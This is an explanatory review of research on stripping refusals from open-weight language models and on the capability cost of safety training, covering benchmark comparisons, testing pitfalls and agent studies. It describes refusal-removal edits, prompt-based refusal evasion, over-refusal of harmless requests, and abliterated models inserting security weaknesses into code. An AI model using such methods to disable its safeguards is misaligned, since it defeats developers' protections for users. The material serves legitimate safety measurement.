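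Young suggests that refusal may overlap with mathematical reasoning inside the model. Yi-1.5-9B kept its score under methods B and C, which is evidence against a strong form of that idea. But the study's refusal counts cover only method A, so B and C may have preserved the math score partly because they left more refusals in place. The grader also required an exact answer format, so some of the lost points may have been for correct answers in the wrong format.

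First-token divergence, which modifiers often quote as a measure of quality, did not predict the loss here either. With method A, DeepSeek 7B had the lowest divergence of the eight models measured but lost 4.5 percentage points on GSM8K, while Mistral 7B had seven times that divergence and lost 0.2 points.

Abliterlitics, an open-source project for examining models with their refusals removed, has compared many more copies of a single original. DreamFast's *Gemma 4 E4B* reports the project's results for 23 altered copies of a small Google reasoning model, 19 of which are attempts to remove refusals. Three of those 19 also had further training. The models had their reasoning mode on for GSM8K, so this is a fairly direct test of the claim that removal hurts performance when a model reasons.

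The original scored 87.0%. Fourteen of the 19 copies scored higher, by 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points, and the other five scored lower, by 6.8 to 26.5 points. DreamFast takes the gains as a sign that removal can improve mathematics, but no gain reaches two standard errors, and all of them depend on a single run of the original. Even two copies with identical weights scored differently, at 87.9% and 88.3%.

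So most of these copies kept their skill at school arithmetic (GSM8K) with reasoning switched on. They held up less well at following instructions. On IFEval, 13 of the 14 scored below the original and one equalled it, for an average loss of about 2.6 percentage points. GSM8K is much easier than AIME, so these results can't rule out the losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found on harder problems.

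The most popular copy, with nearly 800,000 downloads, was among the five that lost heavily. Its score fell to 66.0% on GSM8K and dropped 11.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and it still refused 28% of the harmful requests. A user who picks a refusal-removed model by popularity may therefore get much worse results than the averages in research papers suggest.

Using prompts to evade refusals does not change a model's weights, but it can also lower performance. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported average performance losses of 33.1% in a small Claude model and 7.7% in the strongest model they tested.

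### Why truthfulness falls further than knowledge

In June 2026 an outside tester compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with a refusal-removed copy that had about 216,000 downloads. The copy scored 0.66 percentage points lower on MMLU (83.8%, down from 84.4%), which may be due to chance. Its losses on TruthfulQA were much larger. The share of questions on which it rated the true answer most likely fell by 5.75 points (from 40.3% to 34.5%), and the share of probability it gave to true answers fell by 6.87 points (from 58.3% to 51.4%).

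Abliterlitics tested the same copy separately, and the model-hosting company FriendliAI carries its results. The copy lost 0.3 pp on MMLU and 7.0 pp on the second TruthfulQA measure, so two testers with different set-ups got nearly the same results. All 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models also scored lower on TruthfulQA after refusal removal, as did all 19 copies in DreamFast's comparison.

These versions of TruthfulQA measure the probability the model assigns to each listed answer. Unlike GSM8K, they don't require a written reply, so a limit on reply length can't have caused the drop.

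Arditi and colleagues explained the drop in TruthfulQA scores by saying that the test covers subjects close to those models refuse to discuss. Another possibility is that removal weakens a model's broader tendency to hold back, so that it agrees more readily, including with the popular falsehoods in the test.

Fafuła's share-price experiment offers some support for the second idea. The models made 21,600 weekly predictions about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange, with each original and its altered copy given identical evidence. The altered Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the altered Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The originals refused none of their 10,800 predictions, so the difference didn't come from the copies making predictions that the originals had refused to make. The change wasn't a uniform loss of caution, since the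 altered Gemma model stated slightly less confidence in its predictions than its original, while the altered Qwen model stated more.

DreamFast's comparison included four copies that were not attempts to remove refusals, and the maker of one had tried to reduce the model's hedging. That copy complied with 33.5% of harmful requests, close to the original's 30.8%, but its score on the first TruthfulQA measure fell by 3.7 pp. This fits the idea that lost caution matters more than lost refusals, but the evidence is weak. The drop is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the scores of two copies whose makers had only trained them on other models' reasoning also fell by about 2 pp. Altering a model for almost any purpose may make it slightly less truthful.

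Removal may damage larger models more. Abliterlitics tested one modifier's copies of Qwen3.5 at four sizes. TruthfulQA scores fell by 2.2 pp at 2 billion parameters, 3.7 at 4 billion, 8.0 at 9 billion and 8.2 at 27 billion. The modifier's edits differed between sizes, so scale may not be the cause. The project compares these results with a claim that the copies are "lossless", which is clearly wrong at 27 billion parameters.

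### Answers cut off too early

Testers limit how many tokens a model may write for each answer, because long answers take time and money. If a model hits the limit before it states its final number, the grader marks the problem wrong. The limit has little effect on a comparison between the original and modified models when their answers are similar in length, but removing refusals can change how much a model writes.

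Abliterlitics first ran GSM8K, an arithmetic test, on Qwen3.5-27B with its testing software's default limit of 256 tokens. The original model scored 34.5% and one of its refusal-removed copies scored 60.3%. The original scored lower because it began with remarks about how it planned to respond, and the limit cut off 53% of its answers.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the original model scored 83.9% and the copy 91.5%. The copy's apparent gain had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 7.6. Two other copies of the same model scored 0.4 and 2.3 points higher than the original.

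Abliterlitics treats the remaining gain as real, but the original model's wordiness may explain part of that too. Its score fell to 75.9% under a second grader, which takes the last number in a reply as the answer, probably because the model kept writing after it answered and the grader picked up a later number.

### Answers that never came

A length limit made removal look harmful in another model. FriendliAI also carries the project's results for GLM-4.7-Flash, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Abliterlitics allowed the model 3,000 tokens of reasoning within a total of 4,096. If a model used up its allowance, it returned an empty answer, which counted as wrong. The table gives GSM8K results, in per cent, for the original and four copies with refusals removed.

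| Version | Problems with no answer | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 88.4 | 93.5 |
| Copy 1 | 4.9 | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Copy 2 | 5.3 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| Copy 3 | 11.8 | 81.7 | 92.6 |
| Copy 4 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 93.3 |

Copy 4 seems to have lost 41 pp of its arithmetic. But the overall score is a product of two things:

overall accuracy = share of problems completed × accuracy on completed answers

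GSM8K has 1,319 problems. Copy 4 returned nothing on about 649 of them and got about 625 of the other 670 right, which is 93.3% of those it answered and 47.4% of the full set. The original answered about 1,248 problems and got 1,166 right, which is 93.4% of those it answered and 88.4% of the full set. Nearly the whole gap in overall accuracy comes from problems that copy 4 did not finish.

Abliterlitics concludes that the edit damaged the model's control over how long it reasons but left its mathematical ability intact. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the two models completed different sets of problems. A model is more likely to reach the length limit on a hard problem, so the 670 problems Copy 4 completed were probably easier on average than the original's 1,248. The original might have solved 97% or 98% of those 670, in which case Copy 4's 93.3% would be a real loss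 of ability.

With unlimited room, copy 4 could have scored anywhere from 47.4%, if it got every unfinished problem wrong, to 96.6%, if it got them all right, which would be above the original's score. A tester could narrow this range by comparing the models only on problems that both completed or, better, by rerunning the test with a higher limit.

Other tests suggest that copy 4 lost some ability as well as speed. It scored 1.25 pp below the original on MMLU, a drop of more than two standard errors, and 1.15 pp below on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both tests are multiple choice, and the model did not have to write out its reasoning. The other three copies stayed within about 0.2 pp of the original on MMLU.

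### Whether failing to finish is a loss of ability

For someone using the model, a copy that returns nothing on half of a set of school arithmetic problems is a worse tool than the original, at least under the same output limit, and raising the limit takes more money and time. The test of whether removing refusals destroys the skill itself is how the model performs with a higher limit.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) use a method that would help settle this. They studied prompts and settings that make ordinary models reason more briefly. Because shorter reasoning may only mean that the model stopped sooner, they compared paired runs of the same question at matched reasoning lengths, on 198 GPQA Diamond and 500 MMLU-Pro questions.

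A tester could do the same with an original model and its refusal-removed copy, scoring both after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and so on. If the copy catches up at 8,000 tokens, it has become slower but can still do the mathematics. If its score levels off below the original's, it has lost ability. If the copy is stuck in a loop, as gpt-oss-20b sometimes was after its edit, more tokens won't help, and it makes little practical difference whether the fault is called inefficiency or inability.

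Setting aside empty answers could also hide damage from compounding errors. A model that detects a mistake may use many more tokens to recover from it. An edit that caused more small mistakes could therefore lengthen the model's reasoning at first, and lower its score only later, when the model reached its token limit before answering.

### Mismatched files and faulty set-ups

A false difference can also come from the text the models are given. A chat model is designed to read conversations in a particular layout, with markers showing where the instructions, the user's message and the reply begin. A file called a chat template, which usually comes with the model, produces this layout. If the altered copy comes with a different template, the two models receive different text for the same question.

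Fafuła ran into this problem when the altered Gemma model came with an outdated template, which wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned line breaks into visible codes. Fafuła noticed by comparing the text token by token, discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original model's template. The template DreamFast used opened a reasoning section and never closed it, so on multiple-choice tests the grader read the model's probabilities at a point where the model would normally write prose. This lowered every multiple-choice score by about 25 percentage points until DreamFast corrected it.

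Compression causes similar problems. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits, which is called quantization, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the model slightly, and different programs round differently. In a pilot study, Fafuła compared an original model with an altered one that had been compressed by a different program, and the altered model appeared to express much less doubt. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with uncompressed models, the altered Gemma model expressed slightly less confidence than its original, so the pilot had partly measured the effect of compression. Young's earlier study and Abliterlitics' tests of Qwen3.5-27B also used compressed models, but they compressed the original and the altered copies in the same way, so most of the effect should cancel out.

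Other faults are more ordinary, and a less careful tester could have published some of them as effects of removing refusals. While DreamFast was testing the original Gemma 4 E4B on harmful requests, 108 of the 400 replies came back empty because of connection failures that the software reported as successes. Outdated measurements of the original also made one copy's divergence look 600 times too large. Mistakes and interruptions used up about 36 of the project's 77 hours of computing.

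A grader's format requirements can also exaggerate a loss. For GSM8K, DreamFast used a strict grader, which requires the answer to follow a particular marker, and a tolerant one, which accepts the last number in the reply. One copy, whose maker had both removed refusals and trained it further for role-play, scored 60.4% with the strict grader and 81.0% with the tolerant one. The original scored 87.0% and 88.0%. Most of that copy's apparent loss of 26.5 pp therefore came from how it formatted its answers, and about 7 pp remained with the tolerant grader. Three other copies, two of them almost identical to each other, still lost 14 to 17 pp with the tolerant grader. None of the four left a GSM8K problem unanswered, so empty replies can't explain the remaining losses.

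## The case that safety training itself costs capability

Comparing a model with a copy whose refusals have been removed treats the original's score as the one to match. But the original has already had safety training. If that training lowered its score, removing refusals might recover the lost performance, and the copy could beat the original.

The loss in question has a simple definition:

change = reasoning score after safety training − reasoning score before

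The safety tax is the drop in a model's score after safety training. A model that falls from 60% to 53% has a tax of 7 pp. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and counts any rise as a tax of zero. The tax includes points lost for any reason, so a maths question the model now refuses counts the same as one it now gets wrong.

### Where the idea came from

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) discussed a common worry that aligning a model makes it perform worse, an effect called an alignment tax. They defined alignment as making a model helpful, honest and harmless, so an alignment tax covers more than the effects of safety training. They tested for this effect by placing 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each task. On two sets of Python problems, the smaller models did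 worse with the conversations added, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. None of the conversations showed the assistant declining a harmful request, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on human ratings of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this lowered the model's scores on two reading tests, a common-sense test and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the new training greatly reduced the losses. The model then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still lagged on the other three. Most of this training taught the model to follow instructions, so refusals were probably not the main cause of the losses.

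Ouyang and colleagues cared about the alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that reduce capability only slightly. Its method adds synthetic text to pretraining, and it reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

The average loss had disappeared by GPT-4, at least on exams. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the version trained on human feedback. Scores on individual exams changed more, with the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% and SAT mathematics falling from 91.4% to 86.2%. These percentages are consistent with tests of 40 and 58 questions, which would make the changes only four and three questions.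 The feedback training also covered much more than refusals, so gains from the rest of it could have hidden a loss from safety training.

### A large tax in three reasoning models

The best-known evidence for a tax on reasoning comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They took three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. All three started from the same Qwen chat model. The researchers then trained each one to refuse, using either of two sets of examples:

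- **DirectRefusal** pairs harmful questions with short refusals. The reasoning before each refusal is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!"
- **SafeChain** also contains harmful questions, but each answer follows a long passage of reasoning about the request. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of its examples.

The researchers tested all three models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also tested s1.1 on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, which is 500 problems from the MATH competition set. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

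| Model | Measure | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| s1.1 | GPQA | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| s1.1 | MATH500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| s1.1 | Harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | GPQA | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | Harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | GPQA | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
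| LIMO | Harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated s1.1's harmful answers, but it lowered the model's scores on the three reasoning tests by an average of 30.9 percentage points. That drop is too large to be due to chance. On all three tests, s1.1 ended up below the Qwen chat model it was built from, so the safety training did more than cancel the gains from its earlier reasoning training.

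Training on SafeChain data lowered s1.1's reasoning scores by an average of 7.1 pp and roughly halved its harmful answers. The evidence for this smaller loss is weaker. All five reasoning scores fell after SafeChain training, but only the MATH500 drop exceeds two standard errors. DeepSeek's GPQA score fell by 1.0 pp, which is two questions if the test was the 198-question Diamond version. LIMO lost 8.1 pp on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some tests, and Huang and colleagues present their results as contradicting that.

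DirectRefusal is an extreme case because its examples teach a model to stop thinking after one sentence as well as to decline, and competition problems need longer reasoning. The accuracy figures also don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so some of the lost points may be for questions the model declined to attempt.

The training was also crude by the standards of a large developer. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, used only safety examples and came after all the reasoning training. DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 used reinforcement learning and aimed to improve reasoning and harmlessness together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to reinforcement learning. The results show that safety training can greatly reduce a model's capability, but they can't be used to estimate how much capability a released model has lost.

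### Safety examples in the model's own words

One explanation for the tax is that another model or a person usually writes the safety examples, and training on someone else's style pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning, including in mathematics. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, threw out restatements that rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the rest.

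They used DirectRefusal and two other sets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which include reasoning about whether a request is harmful. The table gives average percentage scores on four reasoning and knowledge tests. The last column gives the share of the original tax that rewriting removed.

| Model and safety data | Before | After the usual examples | After rewritten examples | Tax removed |
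|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |

Rewriting the examples reduced the loss in reasoning in every case, but a loss of 8 to 16 percentage points remained. Some of the recovered reasoning came with reduced safety. The 32-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to one set of adversarial prompts 82.0% of the time when trained on the rewritten examples, compared with 91.6% when trained on the usual ones.

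Another experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the explanation about style. They fixed the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when the model had rewritten none of the examples to 66.4% when it had rewritten all of them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly has the model generate its own safety examples, and also reports a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

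The sizes of these taxes are less certain than their direction. Xie and colleagues limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off many of s1.1-7B's answers. Before any safety training, the model scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, oddly low for a reasoning model and half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. Part of the measured tax may therefore reflect only a change in how much the model wrote.

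In one run, a model learned to refuse without any measured loss of reasoning. Xie and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter DirectRefusal experiment with a lighter kind of training, which leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With rewritten examples, the safe-response rate rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. This is only one run, though, and the same method with the usual examples left the safety scores exactly where they started, which suggests that the training hadn't taken hold.

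### Training with checkable rewards

Sun and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of relying mainly on examples to copy. Another model graded the safety of each response, including its reasoning, against written guidelines. The training also included mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, so the model kept practising both while it learned to refuse.

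At each step, training computes a direction in which to adjust the weights. Sun and colleagues computed one for safety, *s*, and one for reasoning, *r*. If the two conflicted, meaning that their product *s·r* was negative, they replaced the safety direction with

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

This removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. If the steps are small enough, the adjustment then shouldn't lower the reasoning score on the problems used in training. The guarantee is only approximate, because real steps aren't infinitely small, and it doesn't cover skills those problems leave out.

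The researchers applied the method to three DeepSeek reasoning models. The table shows each model's percentage scores before and after. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. The average also includes a fifth test, MATH500.

| Parameters | Average | AIME 2024 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 → 47.4 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 65.2 → 72.0 | 13.3 → 13.9 | 41.4 → 40.0 |
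| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 48.6 → 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 → 73.8 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 50.0 → 51.2 | 67.7 → 64.6 |

By this measure, the new method caused no average loss of capability at two model sizes and a loss of 0.7 percentage points in the third, a 7-billion-parameter model. A simpler kind of reinforcement learning, which rewarded that model only for safe responses, caused a loss of 3.8 points, so the new method's loss was about four fifths smaller.

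The 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell by 6.0 percentage points, which the average doesn't show. The percentages are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so the model solved ten fewer, a drop of 1.1 standard errors. The other six safety-trained versions of that model also scored below the original on this test. Safety training may have made the model worse at harder coding, or the original may have scored high by chance, which would make every version look worse because all were compared with that same score.

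Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, which is probably a real loss if they used the whole test. They give no coding or mathematics scores for this model, so the claim that reasoning survives at that size has little support.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the training included mathematics and code, which could have improved the models and hidden a loss from the safety part. Checking this would require comparing each model with one that had the same reasoning practice but no safety training. Only the net result matters to someone choosing a model, but a hidden loss would matter to the argument that removing safety training restores capability, because removal might reverse that loss.

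How much capability safety training removes clearly depends on the model and the test, so a single figure for the "safety tax" would mean little. Training on STAR-1 lowered the score of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by 4.0 percentage points, but in Xie and colleagues' tests it lowered the score of a different model of that size by 17.1 points.

### Models that never learned to refuse

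Developers could measure how much capability their own models lose to safety training better than anyone else. Some make a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to test what a model could do if misused. This model doesn't need any training removed, so its scores aren't affected by damage from a careless edit.

In its *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI calls such a model "pre-mitigation", meaning an unreleased model "not trained with safety refusals". On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI reports 41.3% for both the pre-mitigation and released versions of o1-preview, averaged over several attempts at each problem. A loss of one or two points might not show up in that comparison, but a loss as large as the one from DirectRefusal would.

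OpenAI's other comparisons come from science tests in its work on dangerous capabilities. On 87 questions of expert nuclear knowledge, o1 scored about the same before and after safety training. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the pre-mitigation version of a smaller model scored 18% and the released version 23%, according to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*. That difference is about five questions and could easily be due to chance.

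Tests on sensitive subjects are a poor way to check whether safety training reduces capability, because the released model may refuse to answer. OpenAI left the released models out of one comparison of biology answers for this reason. Ordinary coding and mathematics tests mostly avoid this problem.

Even a helpful-only model may differ from the released one in more than its refusals. OpenAI writes that it uses custom training and prompting to draw out the most capable behaviour when it tests for risk. If the pre-mitigation model got this extra help, the two models could score the same even if the rest of the released model's training slightly raised or lowered its capability. The figures also date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models go through far more reinforcement learning.

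The average score of Apertus 1.5, a second real product, barely changed during its dedicated safety stage, although the model got worse at competition mathematics. These products seem to have lost much less capability than the models in the DirectRefusal experiments, though some particular skills may have suffered.

### From a tax to a refund

If safety training lowered a model's score by 10 percentage points, removing the model's refusals would restore those points only if it also reversed whatever caused the loss.

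There is good reason to doubt that erasing a model's refusal direction would restore capability lost in safety training. Huang and colleagues let safety training adjust all of a model's weights, and so did Xie and colleagues in their main experiments. If that training disturbed the weights a model uses for algebra, erasing a single direction leaves most of the disturbance in place.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that learning to refuse and losing the ability to reason are partly separate. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised s1.1-7B's safe-response rate from 38.3% to 89.3%, and training on a thousand raised it to 99.5%. In a separate test with larger numbers of examples, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number grew. The model therefore learns most of its refusals from the first few examples, but its reasoning keeps getting worse as more are added. There is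 no obvious reason why an edit that removes the refusals would also undo the later damage.

Removing safety training could more plausibly recover the points a model loses by refusing to answer. Safety training can make a model decline harmless requests that look harmful, and each refusal scores zero. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of such requests before safety training and 22.3% afterwards, even with training designed to limit the problem. Removing refusals should restore many of those answers, which would make the model more useful but no better at reasoning.

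An intermediate possibility is that a model trained on DirectRefusal may have learned to cut its reasoning short, and that this habit may depend on the same direction as its refusals. Erasing the direction could then restore the long reasoning that hard problems need. The model's performance would really recover, even though it had never lost the underlying skill.

To tell these apart, a tester would need three versions of one model: before safety training, after it, and after someone has removed the refusals. The refund is then

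refund = score after removal − score after safety training

Dividing this by the tax gives the share recovered. All three versions should answer the same questions in the same harness, with an output limit long enough to finish. The tester should count refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. A fourth version, with an equally large edit that leaves refusals unchanged, would show how much damage editing does by itself. If removal involves further training, a comparison model should get the same amount of training without the change in refusals, because the extra training could itself produce a gain.

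Huang and colleagues' s1.1 would be a good model for testing whether removing safety training restores capability, because safety training lowered its scores so much. Recovering everything it lost after DirectRefusal would raise its GPQA score by 23 percentage points, nearly five standard errors on 198 questions, and even half that gain would probably be detectable. A 1-point gain in a commercial model would be much harder to detect. With scores near 50% and no question-by-question pairing of results, the tester would need about 20,000 questions for a 1-point difference to reach two standard errors.

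None of the studies described so far compares models at all three stages: before safety training, after it, and after the refusals are removed. Huang, Xie and Sun and their colleagues measured models before and after safety training but didn't remove the refusals. Young, and Arditi and colleagues, removed refusals from finished models but didn't compare them with versions from before safety training.

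The removal studies put an upper limit on how much capability models typically regain when safety training is removed. Even the best of Young's 42 copies gained less than 1 percentage point on average, and none of the arithmetic gains that DreamFast reported was clearly larger than chance. Damage from the edits could still hide a small recovery, but a large one should have appeared in at least some of these copies, unless safety training had reduced the original models' capability very little in the first place.

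## What happens in coding and security work

Most of the tests described so far require a short answer, such as a number, an option letter or a single function. Programmers also use models as agents, which read a file or run a command, see the result and decide what to do next, often dozens of times before they finish. Even if removing refusals does almost no harm to short answers, it could still spoil agent work.

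### How small losses could grow

*SWE-Touch* (2026) ran nine models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models' averages ranged from about 25 to 62 steps per task. Suppose a task needs 50 steps and every one has to go right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent finishes the task 0.99<sup>50</sup> of the time, or about 61%. At 98% per step, it finishes about 36% of the time, so one extra error per hundred steps would reduce the number of tasks it finishes by about two fifths.

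This calculation, like the one for long mathematical solutions, assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Neither assumption fits agents well. Errors probably cluster, because an agent that has misread a problem will go wrong repeatedly. Agents also see many of their mistakes, because a faulty program crashes or fails a test. If an agent repaired nine errors in ten, the two success rates would be about 95% and 90%, and the gap would shrink from 24 percentage points to 5.

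Models differ a lot in how well they cope with disruptions. *SWE-Touch* repeated its test with a user also changing the code. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5, falling from 57.2% to 40.7%. Most of the refusal-removed models tested so far are much smaller than Qwen3-Coder-480B, so they may have little spare capacity to recover.

A loss on a short test can't be put straight into the formula, because a 1-point drop on HumanEval is a drop in whole functions solved, while a step may be no more than opening a file. Performance can also depend heavily on the format of the work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took models trained for agent work and tested them on writing individual functions. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 24.5 inside an agent harness and 5.9 outside it. The 32-billion-parameter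 version did better outside the harness, and did as well inside only with a limit of 75 steps. Results on short functions are weak evidence about agents, so agents have to be tested directly.

### Willingness and ability

A model scores zero on a task whether it refuses or tries and fails. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Willing but Unable*. They asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and an abliterated copy of each, to introduce one named type of security weakness into safe Python code. They wanted to produce training data for software that detects vulnerabilities.

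The researchers used 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets, with three runs of each. Automatic checkers looked for the weakness, and two of the researchers reviewed every flagged answer. The table gives percentages for the original model first, then its copy.

| Model and code | Refused | Made the requested change | Wrote valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, web applications | 0.0 → 1.7 | 31.7 → 25.0 | 100.0 → 93.3 |
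| 3B, snippets | 6.7 → 0.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 85.3 → 94.7 |
| 7B, web applications | 73.3 → 0.0 | 21.7 → 90.0 | 25.0 → 100.0 |
| 7B, snippets | 4.7 → 0.0 | 94.0 → 89.3 | 94.7 → 96.7 |
| 14B, web applications | 100.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 88.3 | 0.0 → 95.0 |
| 14B, snippets | 100.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 96.7 | 0.0 → 96.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter original refused every request, so it looked incapable of the task, but its copy with refusals removed succeeded about nine times in ten. The smallest copy refused almost nothing and still failed at least half the time. It typically failed by returning the safe code with a comment added or by changing the wrong part of the program. Removing refusals let the larger models use an ability they already had, but it couldn't give the smallest model an ability it lacked.

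The copies wrote valid Python in more than 93% of cases, and Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit didn't damage their ability to write code. This is weak evidence, because a program can be valid Python and still do the wrong thing, and the researchers had no tests for whether the rest of each program still worked. They had also kept only copies whose sample answers were still sensible Python, which makes a high rate of valid code less surprising. They report divergences from the originals of about 1.4 to 1.6 and treat these as reassuring. Young discarded every edit above 0.1, though the two measurements may not be comparable.

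The original models refused some requests, so it is hard to tell from overall success rates alone whether ability changed. As with unfinished answers, it helps to look separately at the tasks each model attempted. The 7-billion-parameter original refused about 7 of its 150 snippet requests and succeeded on 141 of the other 143, or 98.6%. Its copy attempted all 150 and succeeded on 134, or 89.3%. Success on attempted tasks therefore fell by 9 percentage points, twice the fall in the overall score. This may be a real loss, but the 150 requests cover only 50 different snippets, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 150 different ones. On the web applications, the same model's success on attempted tasks rose from 13 of 16 to 54 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

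Carleo and colleagues tested one type of weakness in one model family, using heavily compressed models. Each model answered in a single reply, with no tools and no chance to correct itself.

### Ordinary coding by agents

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared agents running on four original models with agents running on less restricted copies that other people had made. Each agent worked on small code projects with planted faults, using the same tools and limits as its counterpart. The study produced 1,500 records of security work, some from extra tests of one original model with different prompts.

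It also produced 800 records of ordinary work, which bear most directly on whether coding ability survives. The work comprised 12 everyday tasks, such as finding a mistaken condition or working out why a test failed, and eight small repair tasks in the style of HumanEval and MBPP. A model has no obvious reason to refuse any of them. Each version of each model tried every task five times, and the table shows how many runs succeeded, with the original version's result first.

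| Model pair | Everyday coding (60 runs each) | Small repairs (40 runs each) | Security (150 runs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 → 24 | 0 → 15 | 1 → 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 → 31 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 |

The Gemma rows are hard to take at face value, because they imply that two models couldn't program at all until someone removed their refusals. The original Gemma 4 31B solved 92.7% of the HumanEval problems in Young's tests, and a model that good at writing functions should not fail all 40 attempts at small repairs.

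A more likely explanation is how each model handled the harness, which in its first version accepted actions only in a fixed format. In a trial on ten security tasks, the original Gemma 4 31B failed at using the tools in all 50 runs, mostly by listing the same files repeatedly or sending malformed commands. The less restricted copy failed at using the tools once.

David and Gervais used a more forgiving harness for the main runs. If an agent repeated a file listing, the harness opened the first relevant file instead. Tool failures disappeared on the ten trial tasks, but the original still solved none of them, while the copy's successes rose from 5 to 10 out of 50. The harness changes may have hidden the original's difficulty without fixing it.

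The original and its copy also came from different publishers. David and Gervais warn that such versions may differ in compression, chat templates or extra training as well as in refusals. An unsuitable template, like the one Fafuła found, could make a capable model score poorly. Whatever the cause, the result applies only to these files in this harness and is poor evidence that removing refusals improves programming.

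The Gemma rows also provide less evidence than the number of runs implies. David and Gervais compared the 31-billion-parameter pair task by task on small repairs and got a p-value of 0.25. The original model solved none of the eight tasks, so this p-value means that the copy's 15 successes came from just three tasks, each solved five times.

The Qwen pair has the opposite problem. Each version succeeded in only one of 100 ordinary coding runs, so the original scored too low for the comparison to show whether the edit weakened its coding ability.

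Llama succeeded just as rarely, but David and Gervais also scored each run from 0 to 5 on whether the agent had read the right file and named the right file, function, fault and evidence. The original Llama averaged 2.72 on everyday coding and 2.17 on small repairs, while the abliterated copy averaged 0.23 and 0.50. In the security tasks, the copy failed at using the tools in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original. This is the strongest sign in the study that an altered model can become much worse at agent work.

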